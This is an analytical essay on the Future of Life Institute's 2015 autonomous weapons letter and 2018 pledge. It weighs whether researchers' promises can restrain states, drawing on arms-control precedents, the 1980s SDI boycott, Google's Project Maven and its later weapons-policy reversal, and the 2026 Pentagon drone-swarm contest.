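# The Future of Life Institute's Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, and whether researchers' pledges can bind states

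## What the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge say

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* is a public promise by AI researchers, companies and other organisations to take no part in making or using weapons that choose and kill people on their own. The institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from powerful technologies since 2014, announced the pledge in July 2018. In 2015 it had published an open letter in which researchers asked for a ban on such weapons but promised nothing themselves. Governments decide which weapons their armies buy, and no government signed either text. People have disputed ever since whether the signatures can restrain governments.

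### The weapons in question

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. Its example is an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that searches for people who match criteria set in advance and kills them. The letter excludes remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles because humans make all the targeting decisions for them, even though a cruise missile may fly a long way with nobody steering it.

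States have not agreed on a legal definition of these weapons, but the wording they are discussing in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), is close to the letter's. The chair of the expert group there has worked from a text, quoted by Sari (2026), that describes weapons with components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats target selection as the core of that definition.

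In September 2026 the chair explained which systems count as autonomous, in remarks recorded in a United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves identified a particular formation, they have determined the targets. If they give the system a category and it works out which objects in that category to attack, the system counts as autonomous. The letter's quadcopter, which has a list of criteria, therefore counts as autonomous.

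### The 2015 letter

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. It is four paragraphs long, and each step of its argument builds on the one before.

The 2015 letter starts by forecasting that autonomous weapons would be feasible, in practice if not in law, "within years, not decades". It also repeats a description of them as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The forecast has held up. By September 2026, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described countries as already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them on their own.

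The signers mention one argument for autonomous weapons, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns them, and one against, that fewer casualties make it easier to go to war. They don't settle this dispute, because they think the important question is whether a global arms race begins, in which each state builds the weapon because it expects its rivals to, though all might be safer if none did. They write, without giving an argument, that such a race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead.

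The signers argue in the 2015 letter that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need expensive or hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the Soviet-designed rifle found in wars all over the world. The signers expect the weapons to then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. They think the weapons are well suited to assassination, subduing a population and killing members of one ethnic group.

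Critics of this reasoning have stressed that whatever makes a weapon cheap and easy to build also makes a ban on it hard to police. The reasoning also leaves the decisive choice to the major powers. According to the signers, a race starts when one of these powers pushes ahead, and nothing in the letter suggests that researchers could stop it by refusing to take part.

The 2015 letter therefore asks for a change in law, "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signers compare themselves with the chemists and biologists who supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They also admit to an interest of their own, since AI weapons could turn the public against the whole field. Both qualifiers narrow the ban, but the letter defines neither. "Offensive" appears to exclude systems that shoot down incoming missiles. "Meaningful human control"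 means that a person must exercise real judgement over the use of force, but nobody has yet settled how much judgement is enough. The signers accept some military uses of AI, saying that it can make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without new tools for killing. The letter comes closest to committing them to anything when it says that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", but this only describes researchers' attitudes, so a signer who later built such a weapon would not have broken a promise.

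The letter drew signatures quickly. On 29 July 2015 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads FLI, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people (Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*). By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, according to *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), an article by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, gave a figure of 4,500 researchers in early 2020 (Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*). In May 2026 FLI's page showed 34,378 signatures from researchers and others combined.

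By the early counts, roughly one signer in seven worked in the field. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky brought the letter publicity, but they were not in a position to refuse weapons work. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, also signed, as did 21 members of his staff, and they could refuse such work.

The Future of Life Institute also published *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), signed by 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, including Hassabis and Elon Musk. They implored the states in Geneva to "find a way to protect us all". Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, pointed out that the demand for a ban appeared only in the accompanying press release.

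### The 2018 pledge

Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at the same conference series, in Stockholm. By then, more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed, according to Conn's report for FLI, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). The institute's page showed 5,218 signatures in August 2026, less than a sixth of what the 2015 letter had collected. Press attention may explain some of the gap, but a promise also commits the signer to more than a request does. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), an item from DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, reports that this was the first time the people involved had individually promised not to develop the technology.

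The pledge opens by stating that AI will play a growing part in military systems, and that citizens, policymakers and leaders must therefore distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. This implies that some military uses are acceptable, so a signer can write logistics software for an army without breaking the pledge.

The pledge then makes the moral argument that no one should let a machine decide to take a human life, because these are decisions "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". The objection is about blame, so better engineering does not answer it. Even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier, the blame when it killed the wrong person would still fall on somebody who had not made that decision, or on no one.

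The signers call their other argument pragmatic. They write that the weapons could become powerful instruments of violence and oppression, especially when combined with surveillance data, because killing people would no longer be difficult, risky for the killer, or traceable to him. They also expect instability between states, since "the unilateral actions of a single group" could start an arms race that the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage.

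The 2015 letter held up the bans on chemical and biological weapons as the model. In the 2018 pledge, the signers stress that autonomous weapons have "characteristics quite different" from nuclear, chemical and biological ones. They also warn that a single group might start an arms race, whereas the letter's concern was a major military power. At the pledge's launch, Tegmark still wanted the world to deal with autonomous weapons in the same way as bioweapons. His position is barely compatible with the pledge's, because the less the new weapons resemble the old ones, the less we can infer from the old treaties about the chances of a new one.

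After their arguments, the signers call on governments to establish firm international rules, both laws and shared norms, that would rule out lethal autonomous weapons. Because no such rules existed yet, they chose to hold themselves to "a high standard", offering their own restraint as a stopgap until governments act. They promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons, and they ask companies, leaders and other individuals to join them.

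Several signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* matter for what happened later. Google DeepMind is listed first among the organisations. The individuals include DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg; Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research; and Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and had given FLI $10 million in January 2015, according to CBS News' *Hawking, Musk*. Dozens of Google engineers also signed.

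Neither Google nor its parent company Alphabet is on the list of organisations that signed, and SpaceX, Tesla and OpenAI are also missing. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) described DeepMind as a Google subsidiary, and a subsidiary cannot make promises on behalf of the company that owns it. Dean's entry names Google as his employer, but this only identifies him and does not commit the company. Google could therefore later sell a military something that DeepMind had pledged not to work on, without breaking any pledge of its own. If DeepMind's researchers had built what Google sold, whether DeepMind had broken its pledge would depend on how one reads one word in the pledge.

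### What the text leaves open

The pledge does not define "support". An engineer who writes the target-selection code for an armed drone clearly participates in its development, but "support" could mean anything from financing a weapons factory to publishing a vision algorithm that a weapons factory later downloads. The pledge also does not define the weapons, beyond a passing phrase about selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Conn's launch release, which the signers did not sign, is more exact. It excludes today's drones, which humans control, and systems that only defend against other weapons, since "lethal" implies killing a human.

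The signers seem to have understood the pledge in different ways. Some give their reasons in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The company Lucid says it will not allow any AI it creates to be used in weapons, a far wider promise than the pledge's because it also covers weapons that a human fires. Another signer wants militaries to hold back until AI has matured in civilian use and people understand how it fails. This is an argument for delay, and it could stop applying once the technology becomes reliable.

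The pledge's largest gap is general-purpose AI. It does not address a system built for everyone and then sold to a military among other customers. The problem was already known, since the founders who wrote to the UN in 2017 had described their own products as technologies that others might repurpose for autonomous weapons. A pledge can also be written to cover it. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so, as Fortune (2022) reported. The omission may have looked minor in 2018, but it no longer does. Google has signed a contract that opens its general-purpose Gemini models to the Pentagon for any lawful government purpose, with no restriction on autonomous weapons, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*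 (2026). Read strictly, the pledge would treat supplying such a model as support for whatever the buyer builds with it, but the text equally allows the lenient reading that Google supplies a tool, as it might supply email, and the buyer builds the weapon.

The pledge also appoints nobody to monitor the signers and sets no penalty for a breach. Monitoring would be hard in any case. Three weeks after the launch, an opinion writer in The Washington Times (2018) called the pledge naive and compared tracing a piece of AI to a particular weapon with hunting for a needle in a haystack. The pledge has no withdrawal procedure either, for signers who change their minds on their own or because of their employers. Alex Turner, the safety researcher whose resignation the OECD recorded, faced this problem when Google signed with the Pentagon. He had to work out the options himself, and writing as turntrout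 in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he told the signers who had stayed that they could honestly explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

### Two senses of "bind"

A promise of this kind cannot legally bind a state. States acquire legal duties through treaties they join or through settled custom, and a private person's promise is neither. Whether it can bind a state in some other sense is still an open question.

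But a promise might constrain a state in practice by making the weapons harder to get or a greater burden to own. One way is for researchers to withhold their labour. Belfield quotes Hassabis as saying that they should "vote with their feet", because they are scarce and each therefore has a lot of power. This is ordinary bargaining theory, in which a group is strong if it can hurt the other side for refusing to agree and can bear its own losses. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre they suspected of working on autonomous weapons with an arms company, and KAIST soon said that it would do no such work. But a university that depends on collaboration is easier to pressure than a defence ministry, which can hire people who never signed. Belfield's argument holds only as long as talent stays scarce.

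The pledge could also make suppliers unreliable. A military that builds on a company's technology needs to know that the company will still supply it in five years, and a public promise by the company's workforce makes that less certain. Belfield judged in 2020 that activism in the field had paused relations between the US military and technology firms, especially Google, and had "perhaps lastingly complicated" them. The state can respond by changing supplier, or by writing contracts that give the supplier no say.

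The organisers hoped mainly to establish a norm, a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, that would lead to a treaty. They wrote of "stigmatizing" an arms race, and Conn reported their hope that the signatures would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement. Experts have helped bring about treaties before, and Belfield cites the part nuclear scientists played in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Walsh, in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), credited the 2015 letter with pushing autonomous weapons up the UN's agenda and helping to start formal talks. His claim is plausible but easy to overstate, because the CCW states had agreed to discuss the subject in late 2013, before the letter, and Russell had already addressed one of their meetings in April 2015.

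This route has the advantage of not requiring every capable engineer to refuse, but it depends on states to complete it. Tegmark conceded this in February 2026, when he wrote that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers had to put the limits into law. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that nine months later the states in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a treaty.

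## Can a pledge slow an arms race? The arguments and the precedents

Most of the published criticism dates from the summer and autumn of 2015, three years before the pledge, when critics were attacking the ban that the 2015 letter asked for. Several of their objections also apply to the pledge, but one of the supporters' best replies applies only to the letter.

### The critics and the replies

Ackerman (2015), the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, raised an early objection in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*. He argued that nobody can prevent armed robots from existing, so the useful work is to make them ethical. In a passage quoted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, he reasoned that people want delivery drones, so companies will keep building quadcopters that fly further, carry more and need less steering, which is also what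 an army wants. He expected robots to follow rules of engagement at least as well as soldiers do. Sensors can establish whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it, he wrote in a passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. He thought we might be obliged to develop such robots if they would reduce casualties.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell replied that the argument about casualties assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each machine aims better. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable, and that claim weakens a pledge more than a ban. A treaty can forbid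 an army to field a weapon wherever its parts come from, whereas a researcher who keeps the pledge but spends a career improving delivery drones has still helped to make those parts.

Another roboticist, Arkin (2015), in *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature*, was not opposed to a ban, but he wanted research to continue because the machines might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. His position is a particular problem for the pledge, which takes the most scrupulous people out of that research.

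Jai Galliott, who studies military robots, once supported the campaign for a ban but changed his mind. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015), he called UN bans "virtually useless" because "bad guys" ignore them, and told doubters to ask anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. The Daily Signal's *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided* likewise argued two years later that a ban would restrain only lawful nations.

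Walsh replied to Galliott in The Conversation that states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the ban on them, and that nobody was using blinding lasers on any battlefield. He added that stigma had limited the use of banned weapons even where states had broken a ban or stayed outside it. Walsh's argument is stronger. Galliott showed that bans are imperfect, but an imperfect ban can still prevent a great deal of harm. However, Walsh was defending treaties, and a pledge reaches only the people who volunteer for it, which Galliott's bad guys won't do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the pledge, argued in 2018 that public shaming had worked on the makers of landmines. That could well be true of companies with customers and a reputation to protect, but it is less likely to be true of a state arsenal.

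Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, expected rivals to sign a treaty and then cheat, and he used game theory to argue against relying on one. Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, reported that Wallace had called the letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In a written response, Tegmark, Russell and Walsh said that they were proposing a treaty and were not asking anyone to give the weapons up alone.

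This answer works for the letter but not for the pledge, because each signer's promise took effect at once and holds whether or not anyone in a rival country promises the same. Supporters could fairly say that no state has disarmed because of the pledge and that its signers come from many countries. But a refusal only matters where researchers are free to refuse and the military needs them, and there is no reason to expect those conditions to hold equally in the United States, Russia and China.

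Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the one prominent critic who commented on the pledge itself. On the day of the launch he told The Verge, in a report that MacSurfer (2018) reproduces, that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy. He said that most governments already agreed with its main promise, and that at least 30 nations had supervised autonomous weapons to shoot down rockets and missiles. He thought the real dispute was over the systems in between, and found FLI's press release ambiguous about them. The governments' agreement was weak, though. A year earlier, in World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), Scharre had written that few countries had renounced the weapons and that most major military powers were leaving the door open.

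Scharre saw a lack of "sustained engagement" by AI researchers in explaining their worries to policymakers. Tegmark took nearly the opposite view and praised the pledge as a shift "from talk to action". Russell's experience counts against Scharre's remedy. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that he had given dozens of presentations, several at the UN, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. He concluded that arguments on the merits play "at best a secondary role" in arms control.

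Scharre and FLI had already argued at length over *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film that Russell made with FLI's money. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise faces and fire a small explosive charge into people's heads, and terrorists get hold of them. Scharre replied in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film worked as propaganda but failed as an argument. He thought the technology was feasible, but in passages quoted by Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) he doubted the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that states could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. He wrote that chicken wire might stop the drones in the film.

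Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered Scharre point by point. In his last reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), he observed that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how institutions will react. He also predicted larger and more autonomous drone attacks by non-state groups, though not on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The war in Ukraine has since supported part of each side's case. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes the cheap consumer drones used there as potent weapons that extremist groups could adopt, but also lists countermeasures such as jamming and physical barriers.

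Scharre remarked in passing that it was already too late to keep crude autonomous drones away from terrorists, because hobbyist parts are widely available. If he is right, researchers' restraint can't help prevent small attacks. Russell fears a much larger attack, by a million drones carried in a shipping container. Building that many would take factories so large that few actors other than states could support or forbid them.

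### The arms race in numbers

Wallace appealed to game theory, and a small example with invented numbers shows how far it supports him. Two states each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. Each gets 3 if both refrain and 2 if both arm. A state that arms alone gets 4, and its rival gets 1. The table gives one state's payoffs, first without a pledge and then with a pledge or treaty that lowers the payoff from arming.

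| This state's choice | If the rival refrains | If the rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 1 |
| Arm, at no extra cost | 4 | 2 |
| Arm, at an extra cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Arm, at an extra cost of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without the extra cost, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival arms. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

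Now suppose that a weak pledge makes arming slightly more expensive, because some engineers refuse and the army has to pay more for others. This takes 0.5 off the payoff from arming. Arming is still the better choice whatever the other state does, since 3.5 is more than 3 and 1.5 is more than 1, so both states arm as before and each ends up slightly worse off. To change the decision, the pledge would have to reduce the payoff by more than 1, which is what a state gains by arming in either case.

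Lowering the payoff from arming by 1.5 is enough to make a state refrain. If this happens to only one state, that state refrains and gets 1, while its rival arms and gets 4. Critics fear this outcome, in which researchers in one country refuse effectively and a rival country takes the advantage. If the payoff from arming falls for both states, as it might under an enforced treaty, both refrain and get 3 each.

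A pledge that acts only by withholding labour changes nothing if it is weak, and if it is strong in only one country, it may leave that country worse off. To slow an arms race, it has to lead to an agreement that binds both sides.

The 4 is only an assumption, and changing it offers another way out. Suppose a government came to believe the 2015 letter's warning that the weapons would spread, and so valued arming alone at only 2.5. It would then arm only if its rival did. Mutual restraint could last without any penalty, provided each side could see the other was keeping to it. Experts might be able to change a government's estimate of a weapon's value even when they can't make the weapon much harder to build.

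### Weapons that states have given up

Human Rights Watch argues that past disarmament shows a ban on autonomous weapons is achievable. But the past bans had different causes, and scientists mattered much more to some than to others.

Biological weapons are the supporters' strongest precedent. In 1966 a coalition of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would be a cheap means of mass extermination, as Russell recounts in Issues in Science and Technology. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would eventually reduce American security, and he renounced them unilaterally in 1969. Britain helped to start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A president had accepted the scientists' argument about national interest. It helped that the weapons were slow and hard to control, and that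 the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Verification contributed nothing, because the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme, the kind of cheating that Wallace expected. The United States kept to its decision anyway, which makes sense if it no longer saw much advantage in the weapons.

Verification mattered more with chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, but states kept stockpiling them for decades. The 1993 convention added inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of members' declared stockpiles. Some chemists opposed these weapons, but chemists had also invented gas warfare. Troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, which made gas less valuable against modern armies, but Syria's government still used it on its own people.

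States banned blinding lasers in a 1995 protocol to the CCW, which took effect in 1998. China and the United States had already developed such lasers, as Walsh pointed out in The Conversation, so a weapon can be banned after it has been invented. The protocol has no inspection system, but armies gave up very little because they kept the lasers they valued most, for finding ranges and guiding bombs. Russell has explored a similar compromise for autonomous weapons, a minimum size that would rule out small anti-personnel drones but let the major powers keep their submarines, tanks and aircraft. His model is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams.

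Landmines were a harder test, because many armies valued them. Campaigners, mine victims and a group of sympathetic governments produced the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, and scientists had a small part in it. The treaty had 161 members by 2015, according to Wallach's *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015), but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Bengio's point about shaming fits the first two decades well. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty, citing the Russian military threat. The stigma had restrained them for years, until they thought they might need the mines.

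Wallach, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, admitted that they would be harder to ban than mines because they offer clear benefits, and that no inspection regime would be foolproof. Inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for nerve agent, but an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which its owner can change after inspectors leave. States gave up biological weapons and blinding lasers without inspections because they had little desire for them, and autonomous weapons are unlikely ever to be as unattractive.

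### The physicists who refused Star Wars money

None of those bans began with scientists promising to refuse work. The closest parallel to the 2018 pledge is a boycott by American physicists in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles, and the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints it in full. The signers said that a reliable defence of the population was not technically feasible, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race.

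By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That is more than had signed FLI's pledge worldwide by August 2026, and they came from a much smaller profession in a single country. Their promise was also easier to keep and check, because a grant has a named funder.

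The boycott failed as a strike. Simon Worden, an SDI official, noted that only a small percentage of technical people and engineers had signed, and that very little of the programme was basic research. In November 1985, Physics Today reported an estimate by Cornell's head of electrical engineering that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Robert Marks, an engineer at the University of Washington, wrote in Mind Matters that he took SDI-related money in 1988 while many of his colleagues refused it. As the signatures accumulated, the SDI office and the Pentagon were funding a growing share of American physics. Physicists at government and industrial laboratories had little say over where their funding came from, and for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign, so they wrote a letter to Congress instead.

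Some opponents of the boycott shared the signers' doubts about SDI. Ruina expressed deep concerns about the programme's goals in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. The Pentagon could also pressure researchers. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators that he was not keen to fund even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims.

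But the organisers were trying to persuade the people who controlled the budget, and had never relied on depriving the programme of workers. They argued in the pledge that taking part would lend a university's name to SDI when its managers wanted prestigious institutions on board to win over Congress. At Princeton, 75 per cent of the physics faculty signed. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that the signers there hoped to create the impression that scientists did not support the programme.

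The physicists probably helped to slow SDI down, but they certainly didn't stop it. Congress gave SDI $3.5 billion for 1987, when the administration had asked for $5.35 billion, as Physics Today reported. For 1988 it approved $3.9 billion of a requested $5.8 billion. It is impossible to say how much of this the pledge caused. Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise* traced much of the disbelief in Congress to technical misgivings. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* pointed to sobering expert studies and to anger in Congress over the administration's new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Even with the cuts, the 1988 budget was larger than the one for 1987, and Congress appropriated $20.2 billion over seven years, by Time's count.

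Marks thinks even this was a mistake. He believes that SDI pushed the Soviet Union towards collapse, and that his colleagues would have prolonged the Cold War if they had got their way. Historians disagree about how much the programme mattered, but his complaint matches the one-sided case in the table, because the boycott put pressure on only one of the two rivals. The physicists would have answered that the shield could not work, so the boycott did not give up the payoff of 4 shown in the table.

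### When governments listen to experts

Political scientists explain this kind of influence with the idea of an epistemic community. Peter Haas's standard 1992 definition is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what policy would solve it. Governments turn to these experts when they are uncertain about a technical question, and the answer can change what a government thinks is in its interest. In 2019 Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, drew on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that organised experts could promote arms control for military AI in the same way. Belfield has applied the idea to AI researchers' activism.

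The theory fits the physicists well, because Congress wanted to know whether the SDI missile shield would work and they had the expertise to judge. Physics Today reported a poll of 549 physicists in which 54 per cent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed.

AI researchers are in a weaker position than the physicists were, partly because they were right that autonomous weapons were feasible. In 2015 arms-control campaigners were saying that such weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". The physicists' expertise told against the weapon they opposed, because they concluded it would fail, but AI researchers conclude that autonomous weapons will work, and a general may take that as a reason to buy them. Their case against the weapons depends on predictions about escalation, proliferation and the behaviour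 of governments, where a programmer has no special authority and Scharre has at least as much. Roboticists such as Arkin also publicly disagree with the signers, so governments hear conflicting expert views.

When Russell addressed the CCW states in April 2015, he argued from national self-interest rather than higher principle, much as the biologists had in 1966. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and the British were not. Russell suspected that they wanted to stay militarily superior to any enemy that might build autonomous weapons.

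## What signatories did when governments wanted their technology

### KAIST and Project Maven, 2018

In the spring of 2018, shortly before FLI announced its pledge, AI researchers twice refused to cooperate with military work and both times got most of what they wanted. In February, KAIST opened a centre for defence AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. On 4 April, Walsh and more than 50 colleagues from about 30 countries declared that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Shin Sung-chul, promised this almost at once, and Walsh called off the boycott within days.

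The episode is weak evidence that a public refusal can constrain an institution. Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, so the researchers may not have stopped anything. The centre stayed open, and Hanwha could still hire other engineers.

Google's case was harder because its customer was the US Defense Department. For the department's Project Maven, Google supplied software that picked out objects in drone footage for human analysts. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. This is the clearest case of staff changing what a company did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. FLI's pledge played no part in Google's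 decision, because it came out six weeks after the announcement. Working on Maven arguably would not have broken the pledge anyway, because people still chose the targets.

A week after giving up Maven, Google published its own AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Google's management wrote these principles and could rewrite them, but nobody at Google could amend FLI's pledge, which DeepMind and individual employees signed. The principles had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google cited them when it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, though it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

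### What researchers told surveys

Two surveys from this period suggest that the protesters were not unusual, although answers depended heavily on the type of military work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They reported in 2021 that 58 per cent strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to work on military logistics. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry. Only about a quarter felt negatively about working on Pentagon-funded projects. The two results are compatible if most researchers object to autonomous weapons but not to working for the Pentagon.

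Both surveys are out of date, because the researchers answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before AI companies had general-purpose models to sell to armies. They also risked nothing by saying they were opposed. Google's staff had jobs to lose in 2026, so their conduct is better evidence of how many would refuse.

### Google drops its weapons clause

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, announced new AI principles on the company's blog. The new principles omitted the earlier list of applications that Google would not pursue, which had included weapons. Hassabis had signed FLI's pledge seven years earlier, and when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 he had secured a promise that its technology would not be used for military purposes.

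An interviewer asked him that year whether he had compromised, and he said he had not, in an exchange that turntrout reproduces. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He also said that the principles had not changed, because their basis had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. His geopolitical argument is serious, and many people in the field share it. But he was wrong that the principles had not changed, because a company that promises never to build a certain weapon gives up weighing that weapon's benefits case by case, and in 2025 Google again allowed itself to do so.

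Hassabis's change of mind weakens the case for pledges. Google's principles had restrained it for several years, until its leaders decided circumstances had changed. FLI's pledge still applied to Hassabis personally, but he defended the change to Google's principles without mentioning the pledge.

### The drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon began a project much closer to the pledge's subject. Its office for buying commercial technology, DIU (2026), announced up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. One official said it would directly affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of these systems.

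Google submitted one of the successful proposals. On 11 February it told the government it was withdrawing, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a longer repost of the story, adds that several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. A spokesperson said Google wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review.

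If the review was the real reason for Google's withdrawal, ethical objections could still stop a weapons project at the company a year after its weapons clause was removed. That gives the pledge's supporters some evidence, but nobody has reported that the reviewers considered the pledge, and the withdrawal did not stop the contest.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone technology, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Musk runs both companies and signed the pledge in his own name, though SpaceX never signed it and he founded xAI only in 2023, after the pledge was published. OpenAI, which did not sign, has been more cautious. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, it takes part through a partner, Applied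 Intuition, and limits its contribution to functions such as voice control. It stays out of weapons integration and target selection, while SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the entire project.

Whether Musk has broken his promise depends on whether a swarm that obeys spoken commands is a lethal autonomous weapon. Voice control alone does not make it one. If an officer tells the swarm to destroy three particular tanks, a person has chosen the targets, and the software only works out which drone goes where. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes something like this in a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, in which one drone led three others against three simulated tanks. The Pentagon video's narrator said that the lead drone would identify what to hit, but the contractor, Auterion, said that a human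 operator had designated the targets.

Other orders would leave the choice to the machine. The contest guidance gives a sample command for the craft to wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If the commander adds an order to attack when that happens, the software has to decide what counts as a threat, which makes the system autonomous under the test that the chair in Geneva described. The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work when jamming cuts it off from its operator, who could not then correct it. UAS Vision reports that later stages of the contest cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

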